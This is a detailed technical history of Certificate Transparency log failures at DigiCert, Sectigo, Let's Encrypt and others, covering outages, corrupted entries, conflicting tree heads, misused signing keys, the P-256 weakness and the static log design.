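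On 28 September 2022, DigiCert was preparing to move its Yeti logs to a larger cluster of servers running Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many machines. Someone sent a delete command to the old cluster as well as the new one. The command erased every data file on every server before anyone could stop it, Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert wrote in *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022). The company stopped accepting new certificates at 19:22 GMT and began copying out the data it could still reach.

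Joe DeBlasio of Chrome noticed that the logs were still answering requests and publishing new tree heads, which did not fit with a failed database. Kurt Roeckx, another subscriber to the mailing list, suggested that this was because DigiCert published each tree head 12 hours after making it, so the public was seeing tree heads from half a day earlier. By the next day the logs were returning only errors.

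How much DigiCert could save depended on the size of each shard. Yeti 2024 and Yeti 2025 were nearly empty, and both were accepting certificates again about three hours after the rescue began. Yeti 2023 came back with five certificates missing, and DigiCert kept it online as read-only. Yeti 2022-2, which had replaced the log that a flipped bit ruined in 2021, was too big to recover. Stradling asked whether DigiCert could at least revive it long enough for others to download its entries. His search site, crt.sh, was well behind in copying the log, and Google's mirror seemed to be too. Rowley replied that the log was "totally dead".

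Chrome retired Yeti 2023 because five certificates, out of many millions, were missing from the log after it had signed promises to include them. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) announced that both damaged shards would be retired from 14 October and that the two restored ones could continue operating.

Two later losses appear to have been small. On 1 August 2023 DigiCert's Nessie2023 issued receipts that it did not honour, and all the known cases fell within half an hour. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023* (Thompson, 2023) reports that Chrome's auditing and Cloudflare's monitoring each detected the fault, but nobody could list all the certificates that might be missing. In January 2024 Chrome found several overdue certificates at Sectigo's Mammoth2024h1, two of which were still missing. *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log* (Ibarra Lopez,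 2024) reports that Sectigo found that disk space problems had corrupted the database, failed to repair it, and gave up two days after Chrome's first finding. Chrome retired both logs.

The longest outage came between these two. Ayer's 2025 talk lists a 2023 failure that affected three logs and lasted several weeks because a database was very slow to recover. He does not name the logs, but they were very probably Nimbus 2023, 2024 and 2025. All three stopped accepting certificates at 11:44 UTC on 2 November 2023, according to Cloudflare's notice to the mailing list, and resumed the following evening, after 30 to 32 hours. They still had a backlog, and if these are the logs Ayer meant, clearing it took the remaining weeks. Chrome still kept Nimbus 2024 on its list.

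The outage also appears to have interfered with certificates unrelated to Cloudflare. Three hours after it began, Google's CA reported a disruption caused by an outside log failure. Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting ACME API* (2023) does not name the logs, but the date fits. The disruption lasted 78 minutes, until staff removed the affected logs from the system that collects receipts.

### DigiCert's four retirements in 2025

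At the start of 2025, DigiCert ran four families of logs. Nessie and Yeti used DigiCert's own software with a Cassandra database. Wyvern and Sphinx used Trillian, Google's open-source log software, with MariaDB. Between April and July, Chrome retired a log from each family.

| Log | What went wrong | Chrome's announcement | Cut-off for new receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyvern2025h1 | Certificates entered the tree days late or were still missing | 31 March | 14 April |
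| Sphinx2025h1 | The same | 31 March | 14 April |
| Nessie2025 | An overloaded database dropped submissions | 1 April | 15 April |
| Yeti2025 | Unrecoverable errors | 9 July | 24 July |

The trouble in March arose because certificates were arriving at two to two and a half times the earlier rate, and DigiCert had sized its databases by the previous year's logs. The increase came partly from shorter certificate lifetimes, which make sites renew more often. Around 19 March, somebody also began submitting final certificates in bulk, in addition to the precertificates that CAs send. These submissions rose threefold at Nessie, ninefold at Sphinx and twelvefold at Wyvern, and DigiCert had set no limit on them for the two Trillian families.

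DigiCert reported in the thread under Blevins (2025), *DigiCert working to address log issues*, that its databases slowed from 3 March, but no alarms went off because its engineers had set the thresholds too high. At 22:36 UTC on 17 March, Google emailed DigiCert that logs were missing the MMD. The message took more than 19 hours to reach the engineers on duty, who investigated and saw no major problem.

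On 19 March the servers for Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 began to crash. The log programs were opening so many failed connections that the database blocked them, and every restart failed until an engineer lifted the block by hand. DigiCert's staff did this repeatedly for a week. They also raised the databases' limit on disk operations per second from 6,000 to 12,000, and then to 18,000 for Wyvern, but actual use never exceeded 12,000, a sign that the machine itself was too small. When DigiCert reported in April, it still did not know what had caused the flood of connections.

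DigiCert first told the public mailing list about a backlog on 25 March. Two days later, DeBlasio wrote that Chrome's audits were regularly finding violations by both logs and asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates, which it did that day. By 31 March the logs were answering requests normally again, but the audits were still finding a significant number of receipts with no entry in the tree. In *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would retire both logs.

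Nessie2025 had also become critical on 27 March. Its disks allowed 10,000 operations per second, but the load needed at least 20,000. Database requests timed out, DigiCert's software mishandled the timeouts, and certificates with valid receipts never reached the tree. Alerts about slow responses had been coming in since 20 March without instructions on how to respond, and nobody acted until 31 March. The warning threshold for the time processors spend waiting on disks was 70 per cent, although DigiCert considered anything above 10 per cent poor. The company blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and the lack of a clear owner. DigiCert itself recommended retiring the log, and DeBlasio (2025) added in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* that Chrome's audits had independently found several of the missing certificates.

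Afterwards, O'Brien mainly advised operators to close a log to new certificates as soon as they see a fault or expect one, because a temporary refusal does far less harm than a broken promise. Sleevi had put the same choice to Laurie in 2016. Rowley answered that the idea was new to him and that DigiCert would add it to its procedures. He also promised to reply to reports within an hour and, where possible, to fix problems within a day.

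### Why Chrome does not drop a broken log at once

Yeti2025 was still working in April but was not expected to last. It held 1.25 billion entries, and DigiCert had tested the software only up to a billion. Nessie2025, which ran on a smaller cluster, had failed at 880 million. DigiCert suggested closing Yeti2025 too and asked the mailing list when to do it.

DeBlasio agreed that Yeti2025 should close soon, but not immediately. The other three logs were gone, so closing it at once would have left DigiCert with nowhere to log certificates that expired in the first half of 2025. A replacement takes around 100 days to pass Google's tests and become Usable, so a shard submitted on 1 April would not have become Usable until around 10 July, after all those certificates had expired. He proposed retiring Yeti2025 on 1 July if it kept working until then. Ayer suggested that DigiCert instead make the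 log ReadOnly and keep it running until its certificates had expired, so that its receipts would still count in full and no site could break.

Because of the rule of two operators, Chrome could retire all of DigiCert's logs at once without breaking any site, but many sites would then depend on a single remaining log. DeBlasio's notices therefore invited CAs to reissue the affected certificates early, though Chrome did not require it.

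Two years earlier, after Sectigo's Mammoth log was retired, Gable (2023), in *"At least one SCT from non-Retired log" requirement*, had calculated for Let's Encrypt how many certificates such retirements could break. If a CA picks two logs at random for each certificate, from eight logs with eight different operators, there are 28 possible pairs. If browsers then retire any two of the eight logs, one certificate in 28, or about 3.6 per cent, loses both of its logs. A CA with 100 million valid certificates would have about 3.6 million broken ones, and it has no say in when browsers retire a log.

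In nearly all of these cases, Chrome also waited about two weeks between announcing a log's retirement and ceasing to rely on it, so that CAs could switch to other logs. During those weeks, the browser still treats the log as in good standing, even if it has demonstrably lost certificates. When Mammoth2024h1 failed, Chrome set the cut-off for its receipts more than three weeks after the corruption. Matt Palmer objected that receipts from the bad period should not count at all. Ayer replied, as O'Brien had after DigiCert's possible key theft in 2020, that the certificate's other receipt, from a healthy log, protects users and that an early cut-off would only break certificates.

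Yeti2025 lasted about a week past DeBlasio's date. On 9 July, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log had hit unrecoverable errors. Mailing list participants also discussed how to save its data, and in the thread *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* one offered to build a program that DigiCert could run beside the log. The program would fetch each requested piece of the record, save it to ordinary cloud storage and direct the reader there. DigiCert could then limit or block direct downloads from the log, so that each piece would need to be read from the failing database only once.

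### Outages since September 2025

DigiCert did not consistently follow O'Brien's advice. In September 2025 Wyvern2025h2 and Sphinx2025h2 kept issuing receipts while monitors could not read most of their entries, and Ayer had to point DigiCert to the guidance it had received that spring. Sectigo's Tiger2025h2 fell below 99 per cent availability in the same weeks, mainly because it was failing to accept submissions. Chrome's team was again the first to notice, and Sectigo then found that the log's servers had begun to restart regularly (Stradling 2025, *Tiger2025h2 submission failures in early September*).

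A user, Le Bihan (2025), reported the next outage on 5 October in *Frequent 502/503 errors from DigiCert Wyvern 2026h1 log*. So many downloads were failing that he could not keep up with the log's growth, even with repeated attempts. Chrome's monitoring had recorded the errors since 02:00 UTC that day, and 23 hours later they had pushed the log's availability below 99 per cent. Chrome asked DigiCert for an explanation, and the log was recovering within about nine hours. DigiCert's Rick Roos thought Let's Encrypt had probably just switched to logs for 2026, which suddenly increased the load, and the number of servers returning stored entries had not grown to match. DigiCert's own checks missed the problem because the alarm required several failures in a row, and a few requests kept succeeding in between. Poorly set alarms were among the faults DigiCert had promised in April to correct.

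Sectigo's Elephant2026h1 log failed because it had no spare servers. Between 22:18 UTC on 23 March 2026 and 13:54 the next day, it answered many requests with errors, and Chrome's team told Sectigo that its availability had fallen below 99 per cent. According to Stradling (2026), *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)*, the log ran on servers in Manchester that were already at full capacity. One server crashed at about 07:00, and a network fault kept staff from reaching it. They restarted its work on the remaining servers, which had no room for it, and a second server crashed. They then waited until every server was up before restarting anything. Sectigo planned to add about two servers within a week and the rest by mid-May, about six weeks before the last certificates in Elephant2026h1 were due to expire.

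## Incident reports: corrupted records, conflicting versions and signing keys

Elephant2026h1 could recover from its outage because its signatures still matched its entries. A log usually cannot recover after signing two conflicting versions of its record, or a root that its entries don't produce, because it cannot withdraw a signature that outsiders already hold.

### One key, two records

Browsers and monitors recognise a log only by its key. Each receipt identifies its log by the SHA-256 hash of the log's public key, and neither receipts nor STHs record which machine or database produced them. If an operator uses one key for two databases, even by accident, outsiders see a single log with two contradictory records.

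According to Certificate Transparency's history of the project, it emerged in May 2016 that Izenpe, a Spanish CA that also ran a log, had accidentally produced a split view by reusing the log's production signing key for testing and development. The conflicting STHs looked just like those from a deliberate split view, so Izenpe could explain what had happened but couldn't prove it from the signatures. It lost its place as a log operator.

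Venafi, a company that manages certificates for businesses, ended up with conflicting versions of its log in 2017. In a 2025 talk, Ayer attributed the failure to a botched recovery. Restoring a log is risky because the backup may be older than the newest STH. If a log is restored with 990 of its 1,000 entries, accepts ten new ones and signs again, it has signed two different roots for a tree of 1,000. To avoid this, an operator has to know the largest tree the log ever signed and recover every entry up to that size before signing anything else. Google had continued to trust Venafi's log after an earlier incident, but stopped after this one.

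Two more logs produced conflicting versions in 2020. Their operator had pointed a test log at the production store, according to Ayer's talk, which does not name the company. Two programs that write to one store can assign the same position to different certificates, or sign heads that the other has no record of. In all these cases the operators seem to have been careless rather than dishonest, and in at least two the cause was a test system that shared something with the real log.

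### The flipped bits in Yeti 2022 and Nessie2024

DigiCert's Yeti 2022 failed without anyone making a mistake of this sort. Cert Spotter raised an alert about the root at tree size 65,569,149 at 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021. Ayer saw it the next morning and wrote to the mailing list. Chrome's team and someone running the open-source version of his monitor replied that they had noticed problems too, so the fault was unlikely to be in his own service.

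A wrong root is evidence of a fault somewhere beneath it but doesn't show where. Later that day Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, about 7,000 places before the end of the tree. The certificate that the log served at that position hashed to a value that was nowhere in the tree. The day after, DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the STH. The flipped bit that Ayer describes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* was the lowest one in the first byte of the hash:

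```
correct leaf hash:   10110111 00101110 ...
hash in the tree:    10110110 00101110 ...
                            ^
             (the other 30 bytes are the same)
```

Andrew Ayer thought a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray, was more likely than a software bug. In his message to the mailing list, he explained why DigiCert could not repair the log. Like the operator of the four-certificate log, the company could neither find a certificate that matched the faulty hash nor sign a second root for a tree size it had already published.

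Signed heads for trees that end before the faulty entry could still be verified, but no later head ever could be. The owner of the affected certificate held a receipt that nobody could verify, because the certificate's correct hash was not in the tree. CAs were still adding certificates to the log when Ayer wrote, and he asked them to stop at once. DigiCert then made the log read-only.

On 9 May 2023 Ayer reported a flipped bit in another DigiCert log, Nessie2024, at entry 65,051,339, which was harder to spot. For each precertificate, a log stores the precertificate as the CA submitted it and a leaf, which contains the certificate's contents without the poison field or the CA's signature. Only the leaf goes into the tree. In Nessie2024 the bit had flipped in the leaf, so the site's public key there differed from the one in the precertificate.

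The damaged leaf matched the signed root, so a monitor that only recomputed roots would not have detected the fault. Detecting it required comparing the leaf with the precertificate stored beside it. The log had committed to a public key that was not in the real certificate, and DigiCert could not correct this, just as it could not repair Yeti 2022. Chrome retired the log on 30 May, three weeks after Ayer's report.

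### Nimbus 2018 and Oak 2022, which recovered

In both DigiCert logs, the wrong value was in the tree itself. If the tree is right and only the stored entries are wrong, the operator can replace the entries, and anyone can check the replacements against the signed root. Cloudflare did this after its Nimbus 2018 log served entries that did not match its STH, as Ayer mentioned when he explained why DigiCert could not do the same.

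The incident report *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) describes a larger repair that Let's Encrypt made to its Oak 2022 log. Oak ran on Google's Trillian software, which keeps two main tables. The first contains the certificates and their submission times. The second contains the positions in the tree, each with its precomputed hash and an identifier that points to the certificate table. The identifier is a hash of the certificate alone, whereas the hash in the tree also covers the submission time. This lets the log detect a certificate it already has and return the old receipt without adding a second entry.

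On 8 December 2021 Let's Encrypt began to split the database that all the Oak shards shared into one database per shard. The migration tool failed to copy some rows of the certificate table, though the table of positions came through complete. One of the missing rows belonged to a precertificate that Oak had accepted on 24 November and put at position 135,227,797. When the same precertificate arrived again on 9 December, several things went wrong in turn:

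1. The log found no record of the precertificate, so it treated it as new, gave it a second position, 158,698,536, and stored it with the new time.
2. The new row had the same identifier as the lost one, so the old position now pointed to it as well.
3. Anyone who asked for the old position received the right certificate with a time 15 days too late, which no longer matched the hash in the tree.
4. When Let's Encrypt began to restore the missing rows later that day, this row no longer looked missing, so the restoration skipped it.

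Nobody reported the problem until 22 March 2022, 103 days later, when Cloudflare's observations reached the mailing list. Let's Encrypt found the cause within a day. It then scanned the first 160 million entries for out-of-order timestamps, which took nearly eight hours. It found 3,483, most of them harmless, because a log adds certificates in batches and some land a few seconds out of sequence. A comparison with Google's mirror of the log, which had copied the entries before the migration, showed that 370 were corrupt.

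The engineers fetched the correct data for all 370 damaged positions from Google's mirror in 12 seconds. Restoring it was harder, because each bad row also served a second, valid position, so overwriting the row would have broken that position. Instead, they wrote a new row for each damaged position under an invented identifier and pointed the position to it, finishing by 28 March. Nobody had to trust Google's copy, because an entry that differed from the original would not have matched the hash in the tree.

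Gable also looked into why the fault had lasted so long. Let's Encrypt's monitor, ct-woodpecker, had submitted most or all of the duplicates. It resubmits old certificates to check that the log returns the original receipt. When it got a different one, it raised no alarm and added the new receipt to its list to follow. Gable thought other monitors missed the fault because most read each entry only once, when it appears.

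A dishonest operator could exploit that habit by properly logging a false certificate, waiting until the monitors had read it, and then serving a harmless version to everyone else. Gable thought this would fail in practice only because most people look up certificates on the search site crt.sh rather than in the logs themselves. A monitor that downloaded the whole log again would catch the substitution, though this would take considerable time and computing. Let's Encrypt planned to do this regularly for its own logs, but a dishonest operator's logs would have to be checked by someone else.

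### DigiCert's exposed key and Sectigo's wrong one

A second copy of the record doesn't protect a log if somebody else gets its signing key. On 3 May 2020 DigiCert put its CT2 log, also known as Log Server 2, into read-only mode. The next day, DigiCert (2020) said that outsiders might have obtained the key through critical flaws in Salt, a program that administrators use to control many servers from one central machine. DigiCert told CAs to replace any receipt that the log had issued after 5 pm US Mountain time on 2 May.

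DigiCert had already planned to close CT2 and stop signing on 1 May, but it postponed the date after hearing from others in the industry. If it had kept to the plan and deleted the key, the key could not have been exposed a day later. The damage was limited to CT2 because DigiCert's other three logs, CT1, Yeti and Nessie, ran on separate infrastructure.

The company did not believe anyone had used the key to forge receipts, though outsiders could not confirm this. Google retired the log from 19 May instead of rejecting it outright, so certificates with its older receipts kept working. Google relied on each certificate's other receipt to protect users.

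In March 2023 Sectigo made the reverse of Izenpe's mistake when its production log signed with a test log's key. Dufour (2023) had announced in *Upcoming Sabre CT Log Maintenance Window (switch to Trillian)* that the Sabre log would move to new software on 15 March. Sabre went read-only at 15:13 UTC and reopened at 16:30 with its own public key but the private key of a test log called Dodo. Sectigo corrected the setting at 12:28 the next day. For those 20 hours, Sabre's receipts carried Dodo's identifier and signature, and browsers did not accept Dodo.

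Sectigo did not tell the mailing list. Later on 16 March a subscriber called Bineesh asked whether the log's identifier had changed and said Chrome seemed to be rejecting its receipts. Dufour replied that he had noticed the wrong key that morning and fixed it.

Any CA that checked the signature on a bad receipt would have discarded the receipt and gone to another log. In *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), SSLMate, the company behind Cert Spotter, tried to count the CAs that had not checked. About 164,000 precertificates from 35 CAs had entered Sabre during the 20 hours. SSLMate looked for the finished certificates and tested those it found against the browsers' rules. Twelve CAs had issued at least one that failed. Those twelve had submitted 153,694 of the precertificates, and SSLMate presumed that all the certificates issued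 from these contained bad receipts. Microsoft, DigiCert and Amazon's CA, which DigiCert operated, accounted for 99 per cent of the 153,694.

SSLMate found only working certificates from six other CAs and concluded that they had rejected the bad receipts, but at least two of the six, Cybertrust Japan and Chunghwa Telecom, may have accepted some. Rob Stradling of Sectigo scanned the websites named in Sabre's entries and reported, in the thread that Dufour had started, 49 certificates from Cybertrust Japan and three from Chunghwa Telecom that contained Dodo's identifier. Those certificates may still have worked because, as Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert pointed out, a certificate with more receipts than the minimum can work even if one is bad. Testing whether certificates work therefore doesn't distinguish CAs that check signatures from those that include an extra receipt.

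Some sites with too few valid receipts stayed up because Cloudflare hosted them. Cloudflare checks each certificate against the browsers' rules. If the receipts don't meet them, it submits the certificate to more logs and sends the extra receipts during connection setup.

Chrome's team treated the 20 hours as reduced availability, as it would any other invalid response, and reminded CAs that they are responsible for what they put in certificates. Rowley thought this understated the harm. When a log is down, a CA gets an error and uses another log, but here CAs received receipts that looked valid, and their customers' sites then failed. He wrote that about a dozen CAs might not have known why, and that Sectigo should have made the affected certificates easy to find. The fault was mild for CT's own purpose, though, because the certificates were in Sabre's tree and Sabre had not broken any promise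 signed with its own key. Sabre therefore remained trusted.

### P-256, the curve that the logs share

Each of these failures affected one operator, so a certificate with receipts from two operators still had one from an unaffected operator. A weakness in the signature method would affect most logs at once.

Log keys are commonly ECDSA keys on the elliptic curve P-256. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can feasibly compute a private key from the public one. The 2013 specification allows only P-256 keys and RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. All five public keys that Let's Encrypt lists for its Willow logs are on P-256, including those for the two shards that cover certificates expiring in 2027.

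On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes 256-bit elliptic curves but not P-384, P-521 or RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because AI companies had found it and nobody had reported a leap in quantum hardware. Valsorda was drawing inferences from a short document, and Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's CA, notes in *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026) that nobody in authority has said publicly what is wrong with P-256.

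On 3 December, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) that Chrome would stop trusting P-256 CA keys on 15 March 2027. The rule covers the keys of root and intermediate certificates, which CAs use to sign other certificates, but for now it does not cover the keys of websites. Hurst (2026) reports in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that 340 CA certificates have P-256 keys, and that about 23 per cent of unexpired certificates on the web depend on one of them.

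Google's announcement does not cover log keys. Let's Encrypt, which runs logs as well as a CA, published its own plans the same day. *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (Let's Encrypt, 2026) also covers only the keys of CAs and websites. As of 5 December, Apple does not appear to have made any statement about log keys, and no log operator appears to have set a date for replacing them. As things stand, Chrome will keep accepting receipts signed with P-256 keys after it stops accepting P-256 CAs.

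An attacker who could compute P-256 private keys could sign receipts with any date in the name of any log that uses the curve. Two forged receipts, from logs run by different operators, would satisfy Chrome's rule for a 90-day certificate that had never been logged. The two-operator requirement limited the harm after the CT2 exposure, but it would not help here because the same method would work on both keys.

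Google has deliberately created a similar situation for some third-party apps that had relied on Chrome's log lists without keeping up with them. As it explained in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, it is adding two "mimics" to the lists those apps receive. A mimic is a key pair with no log behind it. Google publishes the private key so that developers can make their own receipts and keep their apps working. Anyone else can make receipts too, so these apps can no longer rely on them as evidence that a certificate is public.

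To impersonate a site, an attacker with forged receipts also needs a certificate signed by a CA. Tricking an honest CA into issuing one would not keep it secret, because the CA sends the precertificate to real logs. So the attacker needs a dishonest CA or a CA's private key. Until March, a break of P-256 could also supply the private key for any of the 340 CA certificates. After that, an attacker would need a CA key of another type to fool an up-to-date Chrome.

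The attacker also could not remove or change anything in a log, because its hashes do not depend on P-256. The attacker could, however, sign a false STH for the log, which would make the log appear to have published conflicting versions, as Izenpe's did. Chrome's sample checks might catch a forged receipt, but, as in the WoSign case, outsiders could not tell whether the receipt was forged or the log had lost the certificate. Either forgery could lead Google to retire an honest log.

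Hurst suggests that Google started with CA keys because one of them can sign a certificate for any site. He also takes the limited rule as a sign that the attack takes a lot of resources, since he would otherwise have expected Google to ban P-256 in every certificate. By the same reasoning, a log key is a poorer target and less urgent to replace, because it is of little use to an attacker who doesn't also control a CA. But if log keys stay on P-256, an attacker who steals an RSA key from a CA could still hide the false certificates.

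Replacing a log's key is slow because the key identifies the log, so the operator has to start a new log, which usually takes about 100 days to become Usable. An operator that applied on 5 December would have a Usable log on about 15 March, the day of Chrome's deadline for CAs. The 2013 specification would let the new log use an RSA key but not P-384, which the NSA accepts in the meantime.

Post-quantum signatures would be a more lasting fix. TrustFabric, a Google team that develops log software, reports that some logs built with its tools already sign their tree heads with ML-DSA, a post-quantum method. But these signatures are much larger, and receipts are sent inside certificates. By Hurst's figures, a P-256 signature takes 64 bytes and one common form of ML-DSA takes 3,309, so two receipts would add about 6,600 bytes to each certificate a site sends. Google and Let's Encrypt are therefore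 working on Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format that makes logging part of issuance. Let's Encrypt hopes to offer them in early February 2027. Browsers will have to keep accepting ordinary certificates, with their separate receipts, until sites have switched.

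## What the failures have in common, and whether the new log design prevents them

A break of P-256 would be a new kind of problem for certificate logs. Nearly all their problems so far have come from ordinary faults, and Ayer sorted 23 of these faults by type and cause in his October 2025 talk.

| Type of failure | Number | Did browsers retire the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt never honoured | 6 | Yes |
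| Missed MMD | 5 | No |
| Outage of several days | 5 | In three cases |
| Inconsistent STHs | 4 | Yes |
| Lost data | 1 | Yes |
| Entry that does not match its hash | 1 | Yes |
| Exposed signing key | 1 | Yes |

He traced the same 23 failures to these causes:

| Root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The log signs receipts before it adds certificates to the tree | 6 |
| The wrong kind of storage, meaning a database | 6 |
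| Unknown, but probably receipts signed too early | 4 |
| Fragile configuration | 2 |
| Cosmic ray | 2 |
| Manual administration | 1 |
| Too few resources at the operator | 1 |
| Security compromise | 1 |

Ayer blames early receipts for all five missed deadlines and for five of the six unhonoured receipts, though he is guessing in four of these ten cases. The six storage failures consist of four of the long outages, Venafi's botched recovery and a database corruption in 2024.

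### What the count leaves out

Ayer counts incidents rather than logs, so two logs that failed together in 2020 make one entry, as do three that shared a slow recovery in 2023. The number of logs lost is therefore higher than his count of 16 fatal failures. For example, Chrome retired four DigiCert logs in 2025, but at most two of his five entries for that year are fatal.

Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025), a summary of the conference where Ayer spoke, describes his talk as covering failures he detected as a log monitor. His list omits some faults that operators repaired. The only hash mismatch on it was fatal to the log, so it leaves out the corrupted entries in Nimbus 2018 and Oak 2022. None of his failure types covers the 20 hours in which Sabre signed receipts with the wrong key. The list also seems to omit an outage that Ayer reported to the mailing list himself in *DigiCert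 get-entries Outage* (2021). In February 2021, a DigiCert log stopped serving entries beyond position 23,910,770 but kept publishing tree heads.

The list also omits the number of logs and how long each one ran, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its 23 failures alone.

Two later incidents would not change the total. Elephant2026h1 returned errors for about 16 hours in March 2026, and Tuscolo2026h2 refused most submissions for half an hour that August. Neither outage lasted for days, and there is no sign that either log failed to honor a receipt.

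### Who noticed

Incident reports identify who first noticed the following 26 faults, including several that are not on Ayer's list.

| Log | Year | Fault | First noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certly | 2016 | Low availability | Chrome |
| Aviator | 2016 | Missed MMD | Operator (Google) |
| Venafi | 2017 | Inconsistent STHs | Operator, by its own account |
| StartCom | 2017 | Unhonoured receipts | Chrome |
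| WoSign | 2017 | Unhonoured receipts | Outside monitor, after an anonymous tip |
| GDCA1 | 2018 | Unhonoured receipts | Outside monitor (Cloudflare) |
| DigiCert CT2 | 2020 | Exposed key | Operator |
| Trust Asia 2020 and 2021 | 2020 | Inconsistent STHs | Outside monitor (Ayer) |
| Yeti 2022 | 2021 | Flipped bit | Outside monitor (Ayer) and Chrome |
| Oak 2022 | 2022 | Corrupted entries | Outside monitor (Cloudflare) |
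| Yeti 2022-2 and 2023 | 2022 | Deleted database | Operator |
| Sabre | 2023 | Wrong signing key | Operator |
| Nessie2024 | 2023 | Flipped bit | Outside monitor (Ayer) |
| Nessie2023 | 2023 | Unhonoured receipts | Chrome and outside monitor (Cloudflare) |
| Nimbus 2023 to 2025 | 2023 | Outage | Operator |
| Mammoth2024h1 | 2024 | Unhonoured receipts | Chrome |
| Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 | 2025 | Late and missing entries | Chrome |
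| Nessie2025 | 2025 | Unhonoured receipts | Operator and Chrome |
| Yeti2025 | 2025 | Overload | Outside monitors |
| Raio2025h2a | 2025 | Missing files | Outside monitor (Ayer) |
| Wyvern2025h2 and Sphinx2025h2 | 2025 | Unreadable entries | Outside monitor (Ayer) |
| Tiger2025h2 | 2025 | Refused submissions | Chrome |
| Wyvern2026h1 | 2025 | Failed downloads | Chrome and an outside user |
| Twig | 2025 | Refused submissions | Operator |
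| Elephant2026h1 | 2026 | Errors | Chrome |
| Tuscolo2026h2 | 2026 | Refused submissions | Operator |

In 17 of the 26 cases, outsiders noticed the failure before the operator did. Operators mostly caught faults that were hard to miss, such as a dead service or a deletion they had just carried out. They were much worse at noticing when a log was still answering requests but its record was wrong.

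Several operators had evidence of their failures and missed it. In November 2020 the Chinese CA TrustAsia received database errors, attributed them to heavy load, and restarted a server. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, showed that the log had signed a tree head for 228,935 entries, a size it had passed two weeks earlier, and that the root hash did not match the entries his monitor had downloaded. TrustAsia found the cause a day later.

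Much of the outside checking depends on a few people. Ayer accounts for five of the rows and also reported Venafi's failure to the mailing list. Graham Edgecombe no longer runs the monitor that exposed WoSign. In January 2026 Kurt Roeckx, who had helped analyse the TrustAsia failure, wrote that he would probably stop following some logs because he lacked the resources to keep up.

### What the count says about dishonesty

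Nobody has shown that any of the 23 failures was deliberate. To see how much reassurance that gives, suppose each failure had the same chance p of being deliberate, independently of the others. The chance of finding no deliberate failure among 23 is then (1 - p)^23. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

```
(1 - p)^23 = 0.05
1 - p      = 0.05^(1/23) = 0.878
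p          = 0.122
```

A record of zero deliberate failures in 23 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent. For the 16 fatal failures alone, the upper bound is 17 per cent.

Even these figures are too favourable, because the failures are not independent. The 23 failures involve only about ten organisations. DigiCert accounts for at least seven of them, and its logs shared staff, software and badly set alarms. If the 23 are only as informative as ten independent failures, the bound rises to 26 per cent.

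Accidents are also easier to detect than deliberate failures. A software fault usually affects many certificates and shows the same damage to everyone who looks, while a dishonest operator would try to hide one certificate from one victim. If accidents were ten times as likely to be noticed, and 12 per cent of the noticed failures were deliberate, then 58 per cent of all failures would be deliberate. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the count cannot put a useful limit on the share of failures that are deliberate.

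A dishonest operator could also pass off a deliberate failure as an accident, and outsiders could not check its explanation, just as they could not check WoSign's. Chrome therefore treats nearly every incident as if it were intentional, as O'Brien wrote when Chrome retired DigiCert's CT2.

Log experts argued about this after Venafi's failure. On 28 February 2017 an outage of Amazon's storage service stopped Venafi's backups. Venafi's replacement server automatically loaded the last good backup, which was out of date, and signed a 90,161-entry head that contradicted the published record. Venafi noticed and stopped the server about two minutes later, but nine monitors had already fetched the bad head.

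In the thread under Ayer (2017), *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ben Laurie argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that every certificate under the bad head was now in the record, which he thought would meet the intent of the system. Ryan Sleevi answered with a hypothetical "evil" log that signs a bad head, issues a receipt for certificate Z, and then signs a good head that covers every known certificate except Z. Comparing the two heads would not reveal the omission, which would come to light only if somebody produced the receipt. Venafi said that it had issued no receipts in the nine minutes between the two heads, but outsiders could not confirm that.

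Ayer wanted the log removed for a more practical reason. If Chrome kept it, every program that checked whether the log was append-only would raise an alarm at the bad head, and somebody would have to build a system of exceptions.

### Receipts before storage

Under the 2013 design, a log keeps a queue of certificates that it has promised to publish. If certificates arrive faster than the log can process them, it misses the deadline for publishing them, as Aviator did. If the log loses the queue, as GDCA's did when GDCA restarted its server, it no longer has the certificates, but their receipts remain valid.

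Ayer recommends that a log return a receipt only after it has signed and stored a new tree head that covers the certificate. Under this design, an overloaded log slows down or refuses submissions, and the CA can submit to another log. If the log crashes halfway through, the CA has no receipt, so the log is not committed to including the certificate.

The designers of CT had avoided this because they did not want CAs to wait for publication. Waiting is now cheap, because the newer logs publish a batch every second or so. Filippo Valsorda proposed the static design in 2023, and his log software, Sunlight, works like this:

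1. A CA submits a precertificate. The log puts it in a pool with other submissions and keeps the CA's connection open.
2. At a fixed interval, by default one second, the log closes the pool and gives each certificate the next free position in the tree.
3. The log writes the new entries and hashes to storage and publishes a signed tree head that covers them.
4. The log signs the receipts and returns them. Each contains the certificate's position, so that anyone can look up the entry directly.

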